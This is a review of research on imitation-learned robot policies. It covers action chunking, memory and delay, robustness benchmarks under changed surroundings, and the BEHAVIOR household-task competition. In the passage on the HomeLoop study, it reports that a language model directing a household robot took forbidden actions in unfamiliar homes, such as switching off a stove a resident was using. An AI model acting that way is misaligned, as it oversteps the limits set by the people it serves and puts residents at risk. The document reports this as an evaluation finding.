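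### A milder result under other assumptions

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds that in some settings, imitation need not get any worse as tasks get longer if training minimises log-loss, the usual way to train language models. Log-loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did.

The two results are compatible because they assume different things about what a policy can learn. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, Foster and his co-authors assume that training can bring the policy's probabilities for each possible action close to the expert's. Ross and Bagnell's bound relies on much the same assumption. A policy can meet it when choosing from a list of words. But when an expert always makes one exact movement out of a continuous range, a policy that is always a hundredth of a millimetre off counts as completely wrong by this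 measure, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Measured by distance, the same policy is nearly perfect, but its tiny errors can still grow.

The exponential result is more relevant to robot arms, but it describes a constructed worst case, and error growth depends heavily on how the arm takes its commands. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) consider an arm that receives absolute positions and moves almost exactly to the commanded position, wherever it was before. They find that its errors grow as about H² rather than exponentially.

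### Action chunks

Almost every recent imitation policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, from one look at the scene. The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk before it looks again. Two systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made this practice popular after 2023. According to Zeng and colleagues, some leading systems act for half a second to a second at a time without using a new image.

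A robot's success rate typically rises at first as it carries out more movements between looks, and falls only when these chunks of movement get long. This is surprising, because a robot that looks less often has fewer chances to correct itself, and researchers disagree about why it happens.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chunking helps because it reduces compounding. In the example above, the hand drifted further and further off course because the policy kept reacting wrongly to its own drift. The policy can't react during a chunk. Suppose the bad reaction (k = 0.2) affects only the first movement in each chunk of ten. The offset is then multiplied by 1.1 once and by 0.9 nine times, for a total factor of about 0.43 per chunk, so the drift shrinks toward zero. The paper proves more generally that, for systems that are stable when left alone, long enough chunks keep the error in use within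 a constant multiple of the error in training, however long the task is. The chunks don't have to be very long, and making them longer brings little further benefit.

The team tested the idea on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. The demonstrator was a trained policy that always made the same movement in the same state, and the learner received the exact state instead of camera images. Human habits and hidden information therefore couldn't explain any benefit. With 100 demonstrations, the robot succeeded far more often when it carried out slightly longer chunks. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first movement didn't have this effect.

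Chunking requires a stable system. It ruined the policy's performance on the simulated running robot, which has no low-level controller to hold its position. A robot arm that follows position commands is usually stable enough, but a walking robot without a balance controller isn't.

### Do chunks make up for a short memory?

Zeng and colleagues think the short context length of most imitation policies matters more in practice. Context length is the number of recent observations a policy receives, often just one or two images. People remember much more. Someone who grips a drawer handle may pause to check the grip before pulling. Every image looks the same during the pause, so a policy that receives two images can't tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. If it takes in new images at every time step, it may keep waiting. A chunk of actions that includes the end of the pause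 gets the robot past it.

The team tested this on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg onto a table top, pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and doing chores in a toy kitchen. In each task, the policies received two images, predicted 15 movements and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new input. The setups differed only in their demonstrators, which were either people or programs whose movements depended solely on information also available to the policy (researchers call such demonstrators Markovian).

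Policies that copied people did best with an intermediate number of movements between observations. Policies that copied the memoryless programs did best on all four tasks when they made a new observation after every movement. For the table-leg task, the team then added human-like habits to the program, such as pauses of up to 16 time steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Policies that copied this modified program again did best with an intermediate number.

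The failures also fit the explanation. Policies that took frequent observations repeatedly lined up the table leg without ever picking it up or inserting it. In the kitchen, one robot approached the light switch, changed course towards a knob and collided with it. Each movement resembled something a demonstrator might have done, but the movements didn't form a coherent plan.

If chunks help mainly by reducing compounding error, they should help less when something else reduces it. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the table-leg task, first by varying the amount of data. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied a memoryless program did best with four movements per look, which supports Zhang's account. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number shifted only slightly. They also tried HG-DAgger, adding three rounds of 40 corrections each to 200 demonstrations. For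 the policy that copied the program with human-like habits, the corrections did not noticeably change the best number of movements per look. They mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. The endless lining-up remained, perhaps because the corrections came from a demonstrator with the same habits.

A longer context should help more directly, and in these tests it did. When trained on 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, a policy with two images did best with six movements per look, while policies with 16 or 20 images did best with one or two. The other three simulated tasks showed the same pattern. Peak success rose only slightly, though. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, the best long-context policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best short-context policy.

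The two real-world tasks required two arms and delicate handling. In one, the robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, and in the other, it had to work a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. The team trained on 516 human demonstrations of the first task and 540 of the second, and ran each setting 20 times. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Images in context | 2 movements per look | 4 movements | 8 movements |
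|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With 20 runs per setting, the best scores are too close to show which approach is better. On the paper slip, the gap between 85% and 80% is a single success, 17 against 16. There is stronger evidence that the best looking frequency depends on how many images the policy uses. Across both tasks, policies with two images succeeded in 22 of 40 runs when the robot looked often and 31 of 40 when it looked rarely. With eight images, they succeeded in 35 runs when it looked often and 23 when it looked rarely. The robot always made at least two movements per look in these real-world tests, so the evidence for reacting at every time step comes from simulation.

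More context isn't always better. Most of the scores for frequent looking fell again at 12 images, and in simulation long-context policies needed more demonstrations before frequent looking helped. Every extra image adds to the variety of inputs the network must handle. Researchers have also avoided long contexts for fear that a policy would learn misleading patterns from its history, such as repeating its last movement. Zeng and colleagues argue that better networks and larger datasets have made this less of a problem. Even so, on the table-leg, gear and real tasks they used separate networks to process recent and older images, which made the long-context policies perform more stably.

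### Older images and several predictions

Lazzati and colleagues agree that both human memory and compounding error matter, but they doubt that a robot must move in chunks to deal with either. They tested a delayed policy, which computes a new movement at every time step but bases it on an image from several time steps earlier. On Libero-90, a simulated benchmark of 90 household-style tasks, policies that used the current image at every time step succeeded 68.9% of the time. Chunking raised this to 89.2%, and the delayed policy reached 94.0%.

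Using an older image helps partly because people seem to act with a lag. On this benchmark, the image from ten time steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's movement better than the current one. An older image also tends to show the robot before its latest errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. The paper proves that, when the dynamics are smooth, delay limits compounding as well as chunks do. Over a movement of 20 time steps, compounding without delay is on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, in the worst case. A delay or chunk of ten time steps limits it to the order of 11², or 121, provided the policy still copies the demonstrator equally well from the older image.

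Delay alone didn't always match chunking. On the human-demonstrated version of Tool Hang, policies that used the current image at every time step succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and chunking policies 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy benefits from learning to predict each movement from images of many ages, which makes it act like several predictors combined. Combining predictors often evens out their separate errors. To check this, they picked the image's age at random at every time step, and success on Tool Hang rose to 71.8%, close to chunking's result. On three real tasks, with 50 runs per policy, random delays matched or beat chunking.

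They then trained several complete policies and combined them, which raised success to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on another task from the same benchmark. That is a far bigger gain than the one from long context in the simulated table-leg test, although the tasks differ and running several networks takes more computing power.

The amount of data may explain part of the dispute. Zhang's team used 50 or 100 demonstrations for Tool Hang, and Lazzati's used 50 for each Libero task and each real task. Zeng's team used at least 200 in nearly all of its experiments. When it used only 100, it also found that chunks helped a policy that copied a memoryless demonstrator. So the main problem may shift from compounding error to short memory as the number of demonstrations grows.

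Data can't explain every disagreement. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much the demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped. This is hard to reconcile with memory being the main reason chunking helps. They also report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly in practice. Zeng and colleagues respond to Zhang's Tool Hang result by saying that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Leaving out its failed runs could have made the remaining movements look as if they depended on the past. A fair test would be to train long-context, chunking and combined policies on the same tasks, with 50, 200 and 1,000 demonstrations of each task.

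The answer matters for a robot that loads a dishwasher, because a plate can slip or a guest can reach in during the half second when the robot acts without a new observation. Even in Zeng's four simulated tasks, where almost nothing moved unless the robot moved it, policies that copied memoryless demonstrators did best when they took a new observation after every movement. Until the dispute is settled, a team can try several chunk lengths on its own robot. Zeng and colleagues say that few papers test several lengths, although the choice can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

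## How much does performance drop when the surroundings change?

The T-shirt policy stopped working after Toyota reorganised its lab, which suggests that surroundings matter, but many things could have changed at once. Controlled perturbation tests separate the effects of those changes. Researchers keep the robot, policy and task the same, change one factor, such as the camera's position, and count successes with and without the change. The most careful designs pair each changed run with an unchanged run that starts from the same state. Researchers do most of these tests in simulation, because they need thousands of runs and a computer can reset a scene exactly.

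Researchers report the drop either in percentage points or as a share of the original success rate. A policy that falls from 96% to 48% has lost 48 points, or half of its success rate. Counting points makes weak policies look better, because they have few points to lose. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies by changing the scene while a simulated robot was working. A small policy called SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but its success rate was only 26.1% to begin with, and the change eliminated 56.1% of those successes. Two much stronger policies each lost about 14 points, falling from around 80% to 66% or 67%.

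### Moving the camera or the arm

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a large test of this kind from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Many policies succeed at these tasks more than 90% of the time. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of them, which cover seven factors:

- **Camera:** the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
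- **Robot start:** the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- **Wording:** the instruction becomes long and chatty, or describes an object instead of naming it.
- **Light:** its colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- **Background:** the walls, floor or table get a new texture.
- **Sensor noise:** the images become blurred or grainy.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

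In a first analysis of ten policies, changing the camera lowered success by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the robot's starting position lowered it by 60. Sensor noise lowered it by 40 points, changes in layout and lighting by about 30 each, changes in instruction wording by 25, and changes in background by 23. The table gives four of the policies' success rates on the finished benchmark. OpenVLA is an early openly available VLA, OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version, and π0 comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

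| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 10.4% | 13.8% |
| Robot start | 3.5% | 31.9% | 38.7% | 6.0% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Light | 8.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 49.9% | 79.0% |
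| Layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| All changed tasks | 15.6% | 69.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

The last three policies are within three points of one another on the unchanged tasks, but one does far better than the others when the outside camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist. That camera moves with the hand, so its view of the gripper and the object changes little when the outside camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, they almost never succeeded.

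Doubling a camera's distance is a large change, though the paper calls its changes modest. A slight knock to a camera would probably lower the success rate by less than 62 points. In a real room, though, several things usually change at once. Suppose a moved camera leaves a policy with 60% of its successes and image noise leaves it with 80%. If the two effects were independent, both together would leave 48%. When the team tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, 2,000 times each, it consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

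### Memorised movements and ignored instructions

A policy can score well on a fixed set of tasks by learning where each object usually is. To check for this, Fei's team looked separately at the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Extra objects barely affected five of the policies, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. The team concludes that the policies had memorised positions and did not really recognise the objects.

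That's a plausible reading, but the test doesn't prove it. A moved object also requires a different reach, and a policy could recognise the object but have no training in that reach. Policies also do poorly from new starting positions, even though the objects haven't moved, which suggests that unfamiliar movements are at least part of the problem.

When the team deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on one group of tasks that involve picking out a particular object. The team then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. If each training scene is paired with only one task, the image alone is enough to predict the demonstrator's movements, so training does little to make the policy use the instruction.

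Even the paper's own results show that it goes too far in claiming that policies tend to ignore instructions completely. Deleting the instruction hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance on longer tasks, and rewording it lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of keeping the original instruction and adding one irrelevant clause. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its usual success rate, while five other policies kept 60% to 73%. Text clearly affects what OpenVLA-OFT does, though perhaps more through its format than its meaning.

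For a home robot, ignoring an instruction can be worse than trying and failing to carry it out. If someone asks for the plastic cup and the robot reaches for the wine glass it usually fetches, its movements may still look competent.

### Results for newer policies

The 2025 figures are already somewhat out of date. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ABot-M0, a newer VLA, on the standard LIBERO tasks. It succeeded 96.75% of the time on those tasks and, without any extra training, 80.03% of the time on the LIBERO-Plus variants. It beat OpenVLA-OFT by about ten points on the variants, despite being no better on the standard tasks.

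ABot-M0 has the same weaknesses in milder form. It succeeded about 94% to 95% of the time under new light or backgrounds, but only 65.7% with a changed camera and 60.8% from a new starting position. The last figure is nearly double OpenVLA-OFT's, though the arm still failed about two times in five when only its starting position changed. Ma's team ran each variant only once, so the results don't show whether the robot would succeed repeatedly under the same conditions.

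LIBERO-MOR covers more of the path from sensor to motor. Chen and colleagues tested seven policies under 22 kinds of perturbation, at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on the unchanged tasks and fell to between 40% and 63% with the perturbations. Every policy lost at least 34 percentage points.

Two of the policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, succeeded on exactly 95% of the unchanged tasks. Under perturbation, GR00T-N1.7 scored 57.38% and AVA-VLA scored 49.67%, a gap of 7.71 points that was not visible in the ordinary test. Each policy's many runs all reuse the same 200 combinations of task and starting state, so the gap is less certain than it would be with as many independent runs.

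The next table shows how much of its normal success rate a policy kept under some of the changes, averaged over the seven policies.

| Change | Strengths tested | Share of normal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 32.7% |
| Noise in the reading of the hand's position | typically 1, 3 or 5 cm, plus 5 to 15 degrees of rotation | 39.1% |
| Motion blur | mild to strong | 45.9% |
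| Delayed commands | 1, 3 or 5 time steps | 47.7% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1, 2 or 3 | 48.5% |
| Different friction and weight | up to half or double | 69.7% |
| Lost commands | 5%, 10% or 20% of them | 70.2% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 1, 3 or 5 | 78.0% |

Delay is a particular worry for robots that run their policies on a distant computer. Every policy got worse as the delay grew, and with a delay of five time steps they kept only 16% to 45% of their normal success. Losing one command in five did less harm. A delayed command arrives after the hand has moved, which can cause errors that grow during a run, as described in the previous section.

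Policies differ a great deal in what they tolerate. Under motion blur, one kept 2% of its normal success rate and another kept 69%. Without readings of the robot's own joints and hand, three policies fell to 7% or less of their normal success rate, while the other four held roughly steady. A single robustness score doesn't show these differences, which matter because a robot in a dim warehouse with a poor wireless connection has to tolerate different conditions from one in a sunny kitchen full of children.

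The rankings also depend on how strong researchers choose to make each change. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a similar test for long household tasks, warns that two factors at the same severity level may not involve equally large physical changes. Covering 40% of an image is drastic compared with adding one object to a table. The results show what can break these policies, but a building's owner would still need to know how often each change happens there.

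### Friction, weight and calibration

Some changes barely show up on camera. To lift a plate between two fingers, a robot has to squeeze hard enough for friction to carry the weight. If the plate has mass m and the friction coefficient is μ, each finger must press with a force of at least

F = mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram plate with μ = 0.5 needs about 5 newtons from each finger. If soapy water halves the friction, it needs about 10, although the plate may look almost the same.

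Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used simulation to look for the point at which such changes make a robot fail. A Franka arm with a two-finger gripper picked up objects and put them down, while friction, weight, size, balance, obstacles and errors in the arm's joint positions all varied. The first 10,000 runs covered the whole range of conditions. Another 10,000 concentrated on conditions in which the robot succeeded about 30% to 70% of the time. Success crossed 50% at these values:

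| Factor | 50% threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Object mass | 0.42 kg | 0.10 to 0.75 kg |
| Joint position error | 0.010 radians | 0.0004 to 0.020 radians |

A joint error of 0.01 radians is a little over half a degree. At the shoulder of an arm reaching 80 centimetres, it moves the hand by 8 millimetres, which is enough to miss the slot for a plate in a dishwasher rack.

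Friction and weight also interact. Kim fitted an equation for the friction needed to succeed half the time with an object of m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for an object of 100 grams, 0.56 for half a kilogram and 0.82 for a full kilogram. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the last of these, which doesn't match the equation.)

These numbers are a poor guide to how a robot would perform in a real building. They come from one gripper doing one task under a scripted controller, not a learned policy. The runs also included awkward object shapes and up to five obstacles, so an empty table would give different thresholds. Kim has not yet checked the thresholds on a physical robot and expects the trends to carry over better than the exact values. Kim still proposes operating limits such as friction above 0.49, but a robot working at that limit would fail about half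 the time. The limits would have to be much stricter to give the reliability that long tasks need.

In ROBOGATE, Kim also trained GR00T N1.6, an earlier relative of the policy in LIBERO-MOR, until it succeeded 97.65% of the time on one group of LIBERO tasks. It then failed all 68 scenarios in a different simulator, where the scripted controller succeeded every time. Six other policy versions also scored zero. Kim attributes this to differences between the two simulators, but the objects, tables and camera placements changed as well. The policy had learned from a front camera and a wrist camera, while the description of the second simulator mentions only one camera. Because all seven policies failed even the easy scenarios, a mismatch in how they connect to the robot is at least as likely an explanation as a weakness in all of them. The result still shows that a score from one set-up may not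 carry over to another.

### Tests in real rooms

Physical tests are much more expensive than simulated ones, and they rarely match every run in changed surroundings with the same run in the original surroundings. They are therefore better at showing how well a robot performs in a new place than how much its performance drops because of the change.

In *WLA³* (2026), a robot did six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The paper's policy succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0. Both policies had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, so the test covers familiar tasks in changed surroundings.

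Entirely new homes are a harder test. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that earlier policies, including its own π0, were tested in places that closely matched their training environments. The company says π0.5 works in homes that were not in its training data, but calls it "far from perfect". The survey *Physical AI* accepts the result as evidence of broad generalization under the test conditions, but notes that it doesn't show whether the policy can handle arbitrary changes in physical dynamics or in the robot's body.

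Physical Intelligence makes a bolder claim for a newer policy, announcing a "step-change in generalization" in *π0.7* (2026). The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), tested the policy in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. The robot followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill, much more reliably than it did with π0.5.

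The same paper runs a version of the soup-and-tomato-sauce test on real robots. In training, the robot had always put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and had only seen food moved from the fridge to the microwave. In the test, it was told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, and to move food from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, which suggests that a policy doesn't have to ignore instructions as those in LIBERO-Plus did.

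These are the company's own tests, and six rooms is a small sample. By the reasoning used earlier for mugs and homes, even success in all six would be compatible with failure in up to about 39% of similar rooms. The company also admits that its training data is so broad that it's hard to tell how new a given instruction is.

Testing a robot in a single home can overstate how well it will perform in others. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated study, used a language model called Gemma to direct a household robot and connected devices. Across ten new homes, Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Its results on the same tasks in the main test house would have predicted 60.3%. It also began to take forbidden actions, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of the eight homes that included a cooking task, it switched off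 the stove while a resident was using it.

Independent tests with physical robots have grown quickly. In 2025, the RoboArena teams made 612 blind comparisons, all on one type of arm. They chose their own tasks and, for each comparison, ran two policies one after the other in the same scene. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. It used several types of robot, and paid operators did much of the work that students and volunteers had done before.

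None of the eight systems in RoboColosseum could complete tasks reliably in these places without extra training. The three general-purpose AI agents did about as well as the five specialised robot policies (VLAs). In a separate part of the study, policies first learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. Even then, none completed any of the five tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid, and their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Unfamiliar surroundings can't explain that result, because the demonstrations came from the same place and the same robot as the test.

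### Is broader pretraining closing the gap?

Physical Intelligence and others hope that training on many robots, homes and web images will make policies robust to almost any surroundings. Results from LIBERO-MOR give this some support. π0.5, which learned from several kinds of robot as well as web data, had the best overall score under perturbation. It kept 64.6% of its normal success rate, only slightly more than two other policies, which kept just over 62%.

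The older results are more mixed. Fei and colleagues credit diverse training for the robustness of π0 and a variant, π0-Fast. π0-Fast scored highest of all with a changed camera, at 65.1%, but both scored lower overall than OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 succeeded only 6% of the time from a new starting position. These policies also differ in their networks and cameras, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

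In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a policy's pretrained network, robot data and training budget fixed, and changed only what it had to predict during training besides the robot's movements. The original version learned to generate an image of the near future, while the new version learned to predict a compact description of that future, which another network supplied. Success on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks rose from 65.27% to 79.95%, but success on the standard tasks rose by less than four percentage points.

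This gain of almost 15 points came without any broader pretraining, but pretraining still mattered in the same study. When Yu and colleagues started a related policy from random values instead of a pretrained network, its success on the standard tasks fell from 97.65% to 84.40%. In their other comparisons, a network pretrained on images and text reached 81.14% on LIBERO-Plus and one pretrained on images alone reached 70.39%, though the two also differ in design.

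Making the pretrained network bigger doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ma and colleagues tested several network sizes in ABot-M0 on a separate set of two-armed tasks. Success improved up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was slightly lower at 9 billion. They trained each version only once, so the small decline may be due to chance.

The most dependable way to prepare a policy for a change is to include that change in its training. In the two-armed tasks, ABot-M0 trained on both tidy and randomly altered scenes, and its success rates in the two were within one percentage point of each other for every network size. Fei's team trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, which helped much more with changes in what the robot saw than with changes in how it had to move. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with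 a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions.

Performance drops less than it used to when the surroundings change, but pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement. On LIBERO-Plus, the best 2025 policy without training on altered scenes succeeded 69.6% of the time, and the newer ones reach about 80%. A robot with an independent 80% chance of success on each of five such tasks in a row would complete all five only about a third of the time.

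General scores are also a weak guide to which policy will do best after a team adapts it to one building. In RoboColosseum, a policy's rank without extra training was a poor predictor of its rank after 100 demonstrations per task, and the order often reversed. Rankings also agreed poorly between types of robot. A buyer would learn more by giving two or three policies the same amount of local training, then testing them on the robot and in the rooms where they will be used.

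## Where do long physical tasks break down, and can robots be trained to recover?

Even in a familiar kitchen, one small mistake early in a long task can spoil everything that follows, for example when a robot has to take a half-full cup of coffee to the sink, empty it and put it in the dishwasher.

A napkin hides part of the cup, so the robot misjudges the cup's position by a centimetre and grips it off-centre. The cup still lifts off the table, so the robot goes on to the next step. As the arm swings round, the cup slowly tips between the fingers and coffee spills onto the floor. The gap between the fingers hasn't changed, so the task-tracking program still registers a cup in the hand. The robot empties the last few drops into the sink and puts the cup in the rack. It records every step as successful and goes through the puddle on its next trip.

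Here an error in perception caused an error in movement, and the robot then continued its plan from a false assumption. Errors also spread in the other direction. If the plan relies on the dishwasher door being open when it is closed, even a perfectly accurate arm will push the cup into the door. A badly placed arm can also block the camera's view of the problem.

The damage depends on when the robot notices its bad grip on the cup. Before the coffee spills, it could put the cup down and grip it again. After the spill, it can't put the coffee back, and it also has to wipe up the mess with a cloth. If the cup breaks, the robot can't complete the original task.

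A step can also succeed but leave the robot unable to start the next one, as with the slanted plate in the dishwasher. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent chained separately learned skills, and completing one skill didn't always meet the conditions for the next.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by a Stanford laboratory, provides a detailed record of such breakdowns. In 2025, a simulated two-armed robot on a wheeled base had to do 50 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs. People averaged 6.6 minutes per task and 14 minutes on the longest one. At 30 commands a second, an average task has nearly 12,000 time steps.

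The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people teleoperating the simulated robot. They tested each policy ten times per task, with the objects and the robot in new starting positions, and stopped each run after twice the average human time. The tasks and kinds of object were the same as in training, so the competition mainly tested whether a robot could complete a long but familiar task.

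The q-score is the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end of a run, so a robot that meets three out of four scores 0.75. The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks teams by average q-score because it gives a smoother and more reliable comparison than counting complete successes, according to its *Challenge Leaderboard*.

Like other graded scores, the q-score can hide how often a robot finishes the job. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports an entry that averaged 0.70 on both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom, but finished the pie in seven runs out of ten and the bathroom in only two.

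Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, three independent researchers with a budget of about $13,000, won in 2025 with an adapted version of π0.5. They report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) a q-score of 0.26 on the organisers' private test, with 12.4% of runs fully completed. The runner-up, from NVIDIA, scored 0.25 and completed 11.4%.

### Four difficulties

Larchenko and colleagues name four difficulties that long household tasks pose for a learned policy. One is that errors can compound over thousands of time steps.

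The demonstrations also show no recoveries, because the recording system rolled the simulation back to the start of a step whenever an operator failed at it. The robot often closed its gripper on empty air. The recordings contain almost no examples of a closed, empty gripper opening again, so the policy kept it shut and got stuck. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage of the task where no demonstrator had closed it. In a test of 39 runs across 13 tasks, the rule multiplied the q-score by 2.2.

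Different stages of a task can look almost the same. A robot holding a radio sees nearly the same image whether it has just picked the radio up or is about to put it back. In front of a closed microwave, it may need to open the door to put popcorn in, or press the start button because the popcorn is already inside. A policy that receives only the current image can't tell which step comes next.

Finally, there are often several good ways to do a task. A person may pick up either of two cups first, with either hand. A policy that outputs the average of these movements could reach for the empty space between the cups. The winning policy instead started from random noise and turned it into one plausible movement. But it could then reach for the left cup in one action chunk and the right cup in the next. To prevent this, the robot carried out only the first 26 of every 30 predicted movements,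 and the policy used the last four as the starting point for its next prediction.

### Keeping track of the task

To tell similar moments apart, the 2025 winners divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the policy's network to predict the current stage from the camera images. The predictions were noisy. Early in the radio task, for instance, they sometimes jumped to a stage near the end. The system therefore kept the last three predictions. It moved forward a stage if at least two of them were for the next stage, and went back only if all three were for the previous one. The policy received the resulting stage number along with the images.

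The stage number serves as a long-term memory. The policy that came second in 2026 received the current image and two earlier ones, spanning two seconds in total, and its separate progress estimator used at most about half a minute of past readings. Late in a six-minute task, neither had access to images or readings from the start.

He and colleagues tested how much accurate stage tracking helps by comparing it with a clock that moved the stage number forward at a fixed rate. Across 100 tasks, the robot completed 26.9% of runs with stage tracking and 25.2% with the clock. The gain is small, but the clock also gives the policy a rough estimate of its progress, so the test doesn't show what would happen with no stage number.

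Both versions used stages of equal length, which matched the real steps poorly. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026) found that on average only half of the images in such a stage belonged to its most common step. They switched to stages based on labelled actions, such as opening the fridge. The He team tried something similar on 24 tasks, inferring the stage from what the robot seemed to be doing, and the share of completed runs rose from 52.5% to 56.3%. The team had picked the tasks in which actions and stages matched best, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

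Different tasks can look alike too. In a 2026 study by He and colleagues, 17 of the tasks started in the same kitchen. The team sorted the tasks into 17 groups so that no two tasks in a group started in the same room, then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the network, for each group. The share of completed runs rose from 21.3% to 26.9%. The adapters also came with extra training and data, so separating the tasks may account for only part of the gain.

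A policy can do the wrong thing even with the right stage number. In a book-packing task, the 2026 policy from Larchenko's team sometimes reached for the books before putting the box in place, although the stage was correct. Stage tracking may not help with the coffee cup either, because clean demonstrations contain no stage in which the coffee is on the floor.

### What went wrong in failed runs

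The 2025 winners watched failed runs of 15 of the 50 tasks and labelled the causes. In about a third of the failures, the robot was clumsy when picking things up or letting them go. The next most common problem was that it did steps in the wrong order or stopped too early. In other runs, the robot behaved strangely after reaching an unfamiliar situation, fell backwards while squatting, or searched the same area over and over.

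The tasks that the robot never completed usually had one especially hard step, which needed either great precision or an exact sequence of actions. The robot completed longer tasks less often but could still get through a good part of them, and Larchenko and colleagues didn't find that length itself was a fundamental obstacle.

The labels don't always show where a failure began. Objects the robot can't reach have a separate category, but according to the list, this problem occurs especially after failed grasps. If a failed grasp pushes a can to the back of a shelf, the run may be recorded as a reach problem. Poor grasping could therefore have caused more than a third of the failures.

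### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition kept the original 50 tasks, added 50 new ones and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the average human time. The table shows the official private-test results of the top six teams, with the 2025 winner for comparison.

| Team | Tasks | Q-score | Runs fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025 winner) | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star (2026 winner) | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
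| IF1001 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 100 | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 100 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

On the original 50 tasks, with published starting positions, He's team (IF1001) reported completing 38.1% of runs with the shorter time limit, while the 2025 winner reported 11.2% with the longer one. The gain therefore isn't due to easier new tasks.

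Still, the best system failed to finish more than half of its runs, and averages hide large differences between tasks. In three rounds of ten runs each, IF1001's robot picked up the rubbish every time but never finished picking up the toys, where it met 42% to 50% of the goal conditions.

He and colleagues also took the best result for each starting position from all their past evaluations, and 79.5% of these were complete successes. No single robot performs this well, because the figure combines results from different versions of the system, chosen after the fact. It does show that success was possible from most starting positions. But each attempt began in a freshly reset scene, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to carry on from whatever its failed attempt left behind.

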